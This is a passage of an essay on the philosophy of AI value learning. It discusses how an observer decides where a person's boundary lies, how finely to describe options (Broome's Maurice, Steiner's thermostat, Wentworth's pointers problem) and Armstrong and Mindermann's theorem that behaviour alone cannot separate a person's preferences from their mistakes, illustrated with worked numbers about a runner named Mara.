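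Statisticians use Markov blankets to simplify calculations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues gave them a larger role in the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. According to *Multiscale integration*, which applies the theory to minds, a blanket is the boundary that "sets something apart from that which it is not". If so, one could find a person's boundary by looking for conditional independence in data.

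In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue that this confuses a feature of a statistical model with a physical boundary. They call the feature a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it helps a scientist to draw inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket without extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't supply.

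Without those premises, the equation can hold for more than one boundary, as a simple chain shows. Suppose the chain runs from Mara's brain to her nerves and muscles, then to the alarm, a phone network and the computers of the company that made the alarm, and that each link affects only its neighbours, in both directions. Given the state of the nerves and muscles, the brain is independent of everything further along, so the nerves and muscles form a blanket. Given the state of the alarm, the brain, nerves and muscles are together independent of the network and the company's computers, so the alarm is also a blanket. By the same reasoning, so is the network, which puts the alarm on the inside with Mara. The equation holds for all three blankets, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

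Supporters of the free energy principle largely accept this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes the boundaries of blankets as "essentially relative and variable", with blankets nested inside blankets almost without end. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) makes this nesting part of its theory, in which smaller blanketed systems assemble into larger ones, from single cells up to human beings. This is plausible as biology, but a machine meant to help someone has to identify which layer to help.

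Some defenses of blankets make them less useful for finding agents. Critics had objected that some interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies with a mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more variables, provided that slightly leaky blankets count. But if nearly every complex system has a blanket, having one can't distinguish people from weather. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and defends treating the theory as a tool for scientists. On that reading, the blanket is part of a scientist's model, and other scientists could reasonably use different blankets.

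Flames and living bodies pose a separate problem because matter keeps passing through them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) handles this by letting the blanket move, and argues that much of the earlier criticism applies only to fixed blankets. A moving blanket would help with Mara's loose flakes of skin, but those never affected the estimate of her values. It would help less with the lock, where the problem is that several blankets are available at once.

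Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), assumes less than any of these. It begins with a simple simulated universe that has the same laws everywhere, and looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. The idea is that half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one. Nobody has to pick out a candidate agent first. But soap bubbles also meet the condition, and the thesis leaves goals for later work. For large systems such as a street or Mara, the calculation is also infeasible without heavy approximation.

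### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues generalise from difficulties like these. They list four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. Their argument about the boundary uses Jiang's work and the example of the stick, and their argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' admission about variables.

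They argue that one can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle. A program that follows one fixed rule but responds differently to different situations adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

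Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Their examples make a good case that nobody can measure agency without making choices first, but they are less convincing when they call those choices arbitrary. In physics, a car's speed also depends on the frame, but exact rules convert between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Until someone defines frames for agency, we can't say what stays the same across them, though it may be quite a lot. Two useful frames can disagree about Mara's lock, but it is hard to think of one in which she is not an agent.

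Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. That could rule out treating the rock as having a goal. It doesn't settle whether the lock is part of Mara, because the model that includes it and the model that leaves it out make the same predictions about what happens each morning.

### Boundaries that maintain themselves

Some biologists and philosophers think that living things produce their own boundaries. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain a steady state. But a thermostat has its function because a designer or user gave it one, whereas the enzymes and membranes that a cell makes and repairs have a function because the cell would fall apart without them. If that is right, an organism's boundary doesn't depend on the observer. The paper treats Markov blankets as useful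 tools that can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries.

On this account, the lock is part of Mara's surroundings because her body replaces her skin but does not repair the lock. A pacemaker would be too, even if she could not live without it. The answer is less clear if a person's actions also count as self-maintenance, because Mara might buy a new lock when the old one broke, and someone who relied on a notebook might copy it out when it wore thin.

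López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the causal roles in their theory as assignments within an explanatory model. These assignments can change with the scale and with what one is trying to explain, and they don't claim to have removed the observer completely. A mathematical treatment of survival doesn't automatically produce a boundary either. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) works out the conditions under which agents survive, but it begins with agents and environment already separated and states that "in principle any partition is possible".

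Self-maintenance is still the best reason to think that some boundaries are real. But it identifies organisms, which may not be the right things to attribute values to. The patient whose brain halves have been disconnected is a single self-maintaining body, but her two hands may give two records of choices. The account also ties an organism's norms to its continued existence, but people want many things that don't help them survive.

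Another proposal would let physics choose the boundary. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as

χ = W/I,

where W is the useful work that the system brings about in the world and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes in doing so. The agent is then whatever boundary, together with a way of describing what is inside it, makes χ and a related efficiency as large as possible. A boundary that is too tight leaves out parts that do useful work, and one that is too loose takes in parts that process information for no benefit. The theory is very speculative (Fagan also uses it to explore where gravity comes from), but it does treat the boundary as something to calculate.

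The problem is that Fagan counts work as "useful" when it serves goals that someone specifies from outside, so an observer would have to know what Mara wants before calculating where she ends. If the goal is running, the lock contributes a lot and processes hardly any information, so the best boundary probably includes it. If the goal is staying in bed, the lock only gets in the way, so the best boundary probably leaves it out.

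To escape this circle, an observer might guess the goal, find the boundary, infer the goal again from the behaviour of whatever is inside, and repeat until nothing changes, but the result can depend on the first guess. An observer who first guesses that Mara wants to run would include the lock and obtain a Δ of +2.20, while one who first guesses that she wants to stay in bed would leave the lock out and obtain −1.39. Both observers would take their first guess as confirmed.

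## How finely to describe the person, the surroundings and the options

Even if everyone agrees that Mara ends at her skin, an observer still has to decide how much detail to include when modelling her, her mornings and her options. Each of these decisions can change the values the observer infers from the same observations.

### The thermostat and the Doritos

Steiner's example is a simple thermostat with one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns the furnace on while the sensor reads below the set point. In an ordinary house, we can predict what it does quite well by supposing that it wants the house to be at the set point. If somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about them and the upstairs goes cold. It then behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm.

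We could repair the model by saying that the thermostat wanted a warm downstairs all along. But if someone holds a candle next to the sensor, the furnace stays off and the downstairs goes cold too, so perhaps the thermostat only wants a warm sensor. Replacing the furnace with a cooling machine, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, breaks that model as well, because the thermostat then keeps chilling its own sensor. Steiner's series ends with a description that holds in all these cases, which is that the thermostat wants to raise its output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. In that description the word "wants" adds nothing, and we may as well use physics. Each repair makes the model work in more situations but makes the thermostat look less like an agent.

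Steiner described himself in the same way. In the environment humans evolved in, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, he eats those instead, so the model of him has to change to "wants to eat things that taste good". If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin, and to predict that, we would have to describe his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

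He concluded that none of these levels of idealisation is the one that contains his real values. In his view, the fruit model failed because the surroundings had changed to ones outside the range where it works, not because Doritos satisfied some deeper want. For value learning, this means that a computer told to assume that humans are agents and work out what they want would also need to be told which of several descriptions of humans to use.

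### Does better prediction refute the simpler story?

A new option can sometimes be evidence of what a person valued before it existed. If berries are the only food, "wants nutritious food" and "wants food that tastes good" predict the same meals. Once Doritos are available, the predictions differ, and the person's choices fit the taste model. Since that model also explains the berries, one can reasonably argue that taste mattered even before Doritos were invented. Steiner's refusal to say so seems too strict, because we normally correct our views of each other this way. For example, a host who thinks a guest chose an apple for her health may reconsider on seeing her dip it in caramel.

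But an observer who is looking for values can't always follow the rule "trust the model that covers more situations". The chemical model covers more than the taste model but contains no wants, so an observer who followed the rule to the end would make excellent predictions without finding any values. The observer has to stop at some earlier level, and needs a reason other than predictive success for stopping there.

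The chemical model also doesn't show that the taste model is wrong where both apply, and the taste model may need much less computation. Steiner suggested, though, that a model without wants could also need less computation than chemistry. It would replace wants with several psychological parts that reinforce or oppose each other depending on the situation, and it could still predict what people say about wanting. A commenter replied with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player who thinks of Kasparov as wanting to win can predict that he will beat a random opponent, but not which moves he will make. A model that reached the same prediction by working out the moves would have to be about as good at chess as Kasparov. Efficiency is therefore a reason to prefer a model with wants, unless one without them can handle such cases with similarly little computation.

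### Wet mornings and dry ones

The surroundings raise the same question in a form that we can calculate. On the 20 mornings without the lock, Mara ran 4 times, which gave a Δ of −1.39. Suppose that the observer now looks up the weather. Five of those mornings were dry, and she ran on 3 of them. The other 15 were wet, and she ran on 1. With λ = 1 as before,

Δ(dry) = ln(3/2) = +0.41,

Δ(wet) = ln(1/14) = −2.64.

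So Mara likes running in dry weather, and the earlier figure mostly reflected the climate. The observer could split the dry mornings further by temperature, how well she slept and the day of the week. Eventually each morning has its own description. Mara either ran that morning or did not, so the share of runs is always 1 or 0, and the formula returns plus or minus infinity. This would mean that she had an unlimited preference for whatever she did each day.

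A description that fits only one morning can't help to predict the next one, which is a good reason to stop splitting descriptions before they become that specific. Testing the model on new mornings would show roughly where to stop. This test helps much less when the observer has to describe the options.

### Maurice stays at home

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees visiting Rome as a cultured choice.

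These preferences form a cycle, which breaks the requirement of transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. No set of numbers can represent them, because home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home. Yet Maurice's reasons make sense. The usual remedy is to say that he has four options. Staying at home when the alternative was Rome (Hr) is different from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering (Hm), and the ranking

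Hr > Rome > mountaineering > Hm

is perfectly consistent.

With the noisy formula, the inferred values depend heavily on whether "home" counts as one option or two. Suppose Maurice faces each of the three pairs equally often and makes the choice described above three times out of four. Each pair then implies a difference in value of ln 3, or 1.10. With only three options, the differences around the loop have to add up to zero, but these add up to 3.30. The best fit gives all three options the same value, so the observer concludes that Maurice doesn't care where he goes. With "home" split in two, the formula fits exactly. Setting Hm at 0 puts mountaineering at 1.10, Rome at 2.20 and Hr at 3.30. The largest gap in Maurice's values is now between Hm and Hr, two evenings at home that he might spend in the same way.

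Cases like this are common. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) repeats one from Amartya Sen about a guest whose host will eat whatever the guest leaves. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses a small apple over a big one out of politeness.

### Why splitting needs a limit

Broome saw that describing options more finely can remove any inconsistency. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the cycle disappears once A is split into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Similarly, if a shopper bought each of two baskets when the other was affordable, the choices become consistent once "four coffees in March" and "four coffees in April" count as different goods. If observers may split options whenever they like, we therefore learn nothing about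 people from finding their choices consistent.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a less sympathetic example than Maurice. Herb buys shares, and his only aim is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of investing in certain companies when certain others are on offer. Herb becomes as consistent as Maurice if "Fiat when Renault is available" and "Fiat when Volkswagen is available" are treated as different options. If his feelings are stable, this description also predicts his next purchase very well, so testing it on new data would not count against it. The description looks wrong only to someone who thinks that Fiat shares are the same investment whatever else was for sale.

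Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them, which he calls a justifier, could rationally justify preferring one, and as the same otherwise. He also offers a second version with the same effect, which lets Maurice split outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between any two without a justifier between them. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, Maurice has a justifier and his four options remain distinct. Herb presumably has no justifier.

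The rule stops the trick, but whoever applies it must decide what is worth caring about before counting the options. Two observers could watch the same choices and reach different conclusions about Maurice because they already disagreed about value in general. One thinks that avoiding cowardice is a good reason, counts four options, and finds that his preferences are firm and consistent. The other thinks it is vanity, counts three, and finds that he is confused or doesn't care.

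Broome meant this as an argument against the view, which goes back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and reason forbids only inconsistent combinations of preferences. Many people who want to learn others' values would like to hold a similar view, because they hope to find out what people want without judging it. If Broome is right, they can't, because any consistency requirement that rules something out already includes judgements about which differences matter.

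It is also hard to say what the rule permits. Filipović imagines that Maurice goes mountaineering for a different reason. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes the evening worse in a way that counts, which is more or less the same question. And if feeling silly counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred shouldn't.

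### Asking Maurice

James Dreier tried to avoid having an outsider make the judgement. In a 1996 paper that both Mamou and Filipović discuss, he suggested asking Maurice whether he cares about the relation between staying at home and the alternative he turned down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should also have a preference between Hr and mountaineering. Nobody can face that choice, because mountaineering isn't available when the options are home and Rome. But Maurice can imagine staying at home without it being cowardly, and ask himself whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would, his ranking is consistent. Dreier calls preferences of this kind non-practical.

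This gives transitivity some content again, and it relies on Maurice's own preferences. Filipović objects that Herb passes the test as well, because he may sincerely prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Mamou objects that the test may also exclude people it should let through. Her example is Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice. Mauricette picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she picks home over Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy when she could have stayed at home. Her reasons look as good as Maurice's, yet nothing suggests that she would prefer Hr to mountaineering, so she may fail the test. Dreier could reply by testing every such relation, though that would be demanding for anyone with more than three options.

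This also creates a problem for an observer who hoped to infer values from actions alone. Nobody can face the choice, so behaviour can't show how many options Maurice has. The only evidence is his own account of an imaginary case, which the observer has to trust.

Mamou answers that decision theory doesn't specify how to describe options. It assumes that the description already includes everything the person cares about, and then tests whether the person's choices are consistent. He illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most also prefer a programme with a one-third chance that nobody dies to one under which 400 people die. The two pairs of programmes lead to the same numbers of deaths, so economists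 usually call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou points out that this conclusion assumes people care only about how many live and die, and see no difference between being saved and not dying.

This is a sensible division of labour for an adviser, who can ask Maurice what matters and then help him to choose. But an observer's task becomes circular, because a correct description of the options must include everything Maurice cares about, which is what the observer is trying to discover.

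Detailed descriptions also cause a problem within the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Leonard Savage's method of working out beliefs and desires from preferences needs outcomes as specific as "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", because lemonade is better on hot days. But the method also requires a person to have preferences over every way of pairing outcomes with states of the world, including an act that leads to lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. More detailed outcomes add more of these impossible acts for the person to rank.

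Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids this by valuing a coarse option at the average value of the finer ones, weighted by how likely each is. On the figures above, if half of Maurice's evenings at home follow a refusal to go mountaineering, plain "home" is worth 1.65 and ranks between mountaineering and Rome. If nine in ten do, it is worth 0.33 and ranks last. So even when an observer keeps the coarse description, the value of staying at home depends on what Maurice usually turns down for it.

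The remaining possibility is to stop splitting and accept the cycle. Filipović suggests that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others, and Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also argues that it is required only in some cases. Accepting the cycle may well be the most natural way to describe Maurice, and it avoids having to rule on cowardice. But an observer who accepts it can no longer describe Maurice with a reward function over the three places, at least for this part of his life.

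### Whose strawberry?

All these descriptions of Maurice's options use words he would recognise. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number for how the person would judge it if they encountered it. By this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. But the outcome in each pair has already been described, and a machine that models the world in its own way might not describe it as the person would.

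Steiner considered a machine that predicts the world as well as it can, perhaps in terms of particles, with an extra rule that one object in it is a person with desires. If the person wants to eat a strawberry, the particle model contains no eating and no strawberry, only a region of matter that a human would call a strawberry. "Eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same human-level picture as "want" does. Steiner's *The AI is the model* uses the example of Charlie going to the gym and sums up the point as "abstraction is contagious". Once the machine models Charlie as wanting to go to the gym, it also needs human-level versions of "go" and "gym", and eventually of most things he deals with.

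He borrowed two ideas from the study of perception and animal behaviour to explain this. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as a particular organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and mammals, which it detects by their smell and body temperature. The psychologist James Gibson described surroundings by what they allow someone to do, so a door affords opening or locking. Steiner added that an experienced thief may see ways around it. Two people in front of the same door can therefore have different options, and an observer who lists only "open" and "leave shut" has misdescribed the thief's.

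Steiner thinks that a machine with a complete understanding of humans might in theory translate the human-level model into physics just once. The translation would have to assign values to whole histories of the universe, since people care about how long things last and how they change, and it would be far too big to build or use. In practice the machine would have to keep going back to the human-level model. Steiner gave up his earlier hope of extracting a compact set of values that a separate planning system could use.

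### Wanting things that may not exist

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from the fact that people care about the world itself, not just how it looks to them. Someone who wants their friends to be happy would not be satisfied with friends who only seemed happy. But people also picture the world in their own way, and the picture may be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, for example. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for this person.

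Wentworth puts the problem in terms of latent variables, which are the things in a model that have to be inferred because nobody observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent variables in this sense, since the eye receives only light. He assumes an ideally rational person, who chooses the action that maximises

E[u(X)],

where X stands for the variables in that person's own model of the world, u for how much they value each state of those variables, and E for the average over what they think might be true. Their choices depend on this average, which is only their estimate of how well things are going. What they care about is u(X) itself, and they may never learn it. A person who hopes that somebody who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life may never find out.

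Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour therefore leaves much about their values undetermined. Most people care to some degree about strangers they can never affect, and none of their choices can show how much. A machine that asks for opinions can also be misled, because people judge a world by what they believe about it, which may differ from what is true. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. People rank such a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide, so the machine learns that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

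Having people rank the machine's possible actions instead would help only if they could foresee the results, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Someone living before modern science could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. If the machine plans with the person's model, it inherits their mistakes, but its own, better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

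Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike that of ghosts, do correspond to something in the world. "Tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the earth, and looking at one tree tells us something about others. An alien with a very different way of thinking could notice that pattern too. He expects that there is a general method for matching one model's concepts to another's, as long as the method can report that some concepts match nothing. One commenter on *The Pointers Problem* thought it was a mistake to look for such a method from the outside. People often find out that something they cared about never existed, and the commenter wanted the machine to learn from them how such discoveries should be handled. Another reader suggested that a machine that understands English can already match its concepts to ours, because people can just tell it what they want. That probably works for strawberries,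 but it works less well for a fusion power generator if the person's idea of one includes safety features that the machine's more abstract idea leaves out.

The same problem arises with more ordinary beliefs than a belief in ghosts. Suppose Mara runs because she thinks it sweats out toxins, but nothing in her body matches her idea of them. An assistant that knows this could decide that she wants the toxins gone, which running can't achieve, and let her sleep. It could decide that she wants good health, which is the nearest real thing, and wake her. Or it could decide that she wants to feel cleansed, and recommend a sauna. Her 30 mornings fit all three interpretations equally well, because she believes running achieves all three goals.

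## Separating what people want from how well they choose

Suppose an observer has decided what counts as part of Mara and how to describe her mornings and her options, and has watched her long enough to predict what she will do in any situation. They still don't know which of her actions get her what she wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that her behaviour alone can't settle this, however much of it the observer knows. They also argued that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same facts.

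### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write π for the person's policy, R for the reward function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and p for the planner. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R. Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function remains possible.

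Suppose that Mara always runs when the lock is on and never when it is off, and that she either loves running or hates it. Two situations with two actions each allow four policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the two reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. If Mara loves running, 4 of the 16 produce her behavior, and if she hates it, 4 of the 16 do. An observer who starts out thinking that all 16 planners are equally likely, and that Mara is as likely to love running as to hate it, will still think love and hate equally likely after learning her entire policy.

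To do better, the observer has to treat some planners as likelier than others. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we can't work out what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Successful methods for inferring rewards don't contradict the theorem, because they supply the missing part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, assumed that a learner's losses shrink over time, which is an assumption about the planner.

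Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is harmless, because doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it changes neither the best policy nor the person's ranking of outcomes. The second is that two reward functions can recommend the same actions in one environment and different actions in another. An observer can tell these functions apart by watching the person in enough environments, if the person always chooses well. Without that guarantee, each new environment just makes the policy longer, and Theorem 1 still applies to it.

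### How much a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that doesn't know R might look for a way of acting that is fairly safe whatever R turns out to be. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy, as measured by the correct reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here π is the assistant's own policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect to collect, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could expect to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and four colleagues studied machines that receive only a corrupted version of their true reward. They proved that if such a machine has no information about the corruption, any policy it follows could incur at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this result to human preferences by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version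 of the ideal behaviour.

The proof compares a reward function, R, with its negative, −R. It uses the R with the widest gap between the best achievable total reward, M, and the worst, m. If R is correct, a policy that collects v has a regret of M − v. If −R is correct, the same policy collects −v when it could have collected −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

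For example, suppose an assistant scores 1 each morning it correctly decides whether to wake Mara and −1 each morning it decides wrongly. If it always wakes her, its regret is 2 per morning if she doesn't want to run. If it wakes her every other morning, its regret averages 1 per morning whether or not she wants to run, and no other rule has a lower worst-case regret.

A referee thought that this bound had taken little work to carry over, and that the important part of the paper was about simplicity. The report is among the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published under the paper's title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

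### Three very simple explanations

Theorems like these are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The planner that ignores R looks like a cheat, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't. They constructed three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy:

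1. An indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π regardless, and every action is worth 0. Mara wants nothing and does what she does anyway.
2. A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Mara never makes a mistake.
3. An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. What Mara does is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and the planner picks the lowest. Everything she does is a mistake.

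They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

A program that prints the simplest pair fitting Mara's behaviour needs only a short addition to print her policy, which it gets by applying the planner to the reward function. With another short addition, it can turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. For instance, it can add a reward of 0 and an instruction to ignore it. So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if these additions are short in it.

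They also proved that complexity can't reliably distinguish a pair from its negative. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two minus signs cancel. If (p, R) describes a chess player who wants to win and plays well, (−p, −R) describes one who wants to lose and is so bad at losing that they win. A short addition converts either program into the other, so their complexities are close. Even if the sensible account of Mara were very simple, an account with all her wants reversed would be about as simple.

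### Mara with a minus sign

The noisy formula gives the same result. Mara's 20 mornings without the lock determine only the product of λ and Δ, which is −1.39. If λ = 1, as before, Δ is −1.39 and she prefers to stay in bed. If λ = −1, meaning she picks the worse option more often than the better one, Δ is +1.39 and she prefers to run. Both models give her a 20 per cent chance of running.

Economists never encounter a negative λ because, in Rawat and Rust's derivation, λ is one divided by a measure of how widely the factors known only to the chooser vary, and this measure can't be negative. Computer scientists assume that λ is positive because they assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. In both cases, the model determines the sign of λ, whatever the person chose on the 20 mornings.

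Hardly anyone would accept λ = −1 for Mara, even though the resulting Δ of +1.39 has the sign she would probably choose herself when she sets the alarm. The model looks even odder on the mornings with the lock, when Δ is −2.20, so the lock reduces the appeal of running by 3.58. In this model, Mara likes lying in bed more when she can't silence the alarm. We find that absurd because we already know, from outside her 30 mornings, that people dislike alarms.

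A much more believable planner can also reverse the sign. Suppose that getting out of a warm bed takes willpower, and that this acts like a weight of 3 against running, though it isn't part of what Mara wants. Then Δ − 3 = −1.39, so Δ is +1.61. If the weight is only 1, Δ is −0.39. We can't determine from the 20 mornings how large the weight is, or whether there is one.

### What is proved and what is argued

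Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair, which matches human judgements about what is rational, is more complex than the three odd ones. They give qualitative reasons for this claim (their Conjecture 9) but do not prove it.

They point out that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A complete planner has to account for how strong anchoring is in every case, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People who can easily spot a friend's mistakes may therefore underestimate how long a program would have to be to do the same.

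Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An account of Mara's mistakes would therefore reflect the judgements of whoever produced it as well as her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

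These reasons don't quite establish the conjecture. They make it likely that the sensible pair is complex, but a program that reproduces everything Mara would do in any situation must be complex too. The shortest such program might work by representing what she wants and how she tries to get it. In that case the sensible pair would be the simplest pair, and the program for the indifferent planner would contain it, plus a few lines to disguise it. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

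Small differences in length could also matter a great deal. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so a pair that needs ten more digits starts out 1,024 times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest, it could easily start out more likely than each of the three odd ones. Its advantage over its own negative is less certain, because a planner that looks for the highest reward has to compare numbers, and replacing "greater than" with "less than" makes it look for the lowest without adding a symbol.

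Critics have also objected that the same argument would count against using simplicity as a guide in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which can also be paired in odd ways. For example, the universe might have begun as an empty void, with a single law listing everything that would ever happen. Physicists have not finished their search for the true laws either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to them.

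Armstrong's main answer is that the sensible pair has to specify both Mara's behaviour and how far each of her actions falls short of what would be best for her. The shortfall is trivial to specify in the three odd pairs, since she is either never wrong or always wrong by the same amount. He compares the pairs to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless the second picture can be worked out easily from the first. Nobody has found an easy way to work out people's mistakes from their behaviour, and he takes this as evidence that there isn't one.

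But this assumes part of what is in dispute. If the shortest program for Mara's behaviour already uses her wants to produce it, describing her mistakes as well takes almost no extra symbols. A draft of the paper formalised the same step by assuming that describing a person's behaviour and mistakes together takes over 5C more symbols than describing the behaviour alone, where C is a constant with no stated upper limit. A NIPS reviewer objected that this was a strong assumption without a justification, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

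It is hard to say which program is shorter, since nobody can write either of them. The conjecture still seems more likely than not, because it would be surprising if the shortest description of a human brain had exactly two parts, one for wants and one for pursuing them. The description would probably have many parts, and even after finding it, someone would have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

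### Changing the measure of simplicity

An account's complexity depends on the programming language it is written in. One could invent a language in which the sensible account of Mara is the single character 0 and every rival is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. For any two languages, the lengths of the same account differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how long that translator might need to be.

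Whoever designed the convenient language would already have to know the sensible account, so the problem would only move to the design of the language. Armstrong thinks people are in a similar position. Separating someone's wants from their mistakes feels easy to us because we have a built-in understanding of other minds, but it would look very complicated to anything without one. People often agree about who is being irrational, even though Theorem 1 applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation.

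Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to work out what Mara would do once for every action she could take to find the action worth 1. But the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself, and the greedy one is nearly as fast if it can take a short cut by reading the program for its reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help because each odd pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

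### Looking inside

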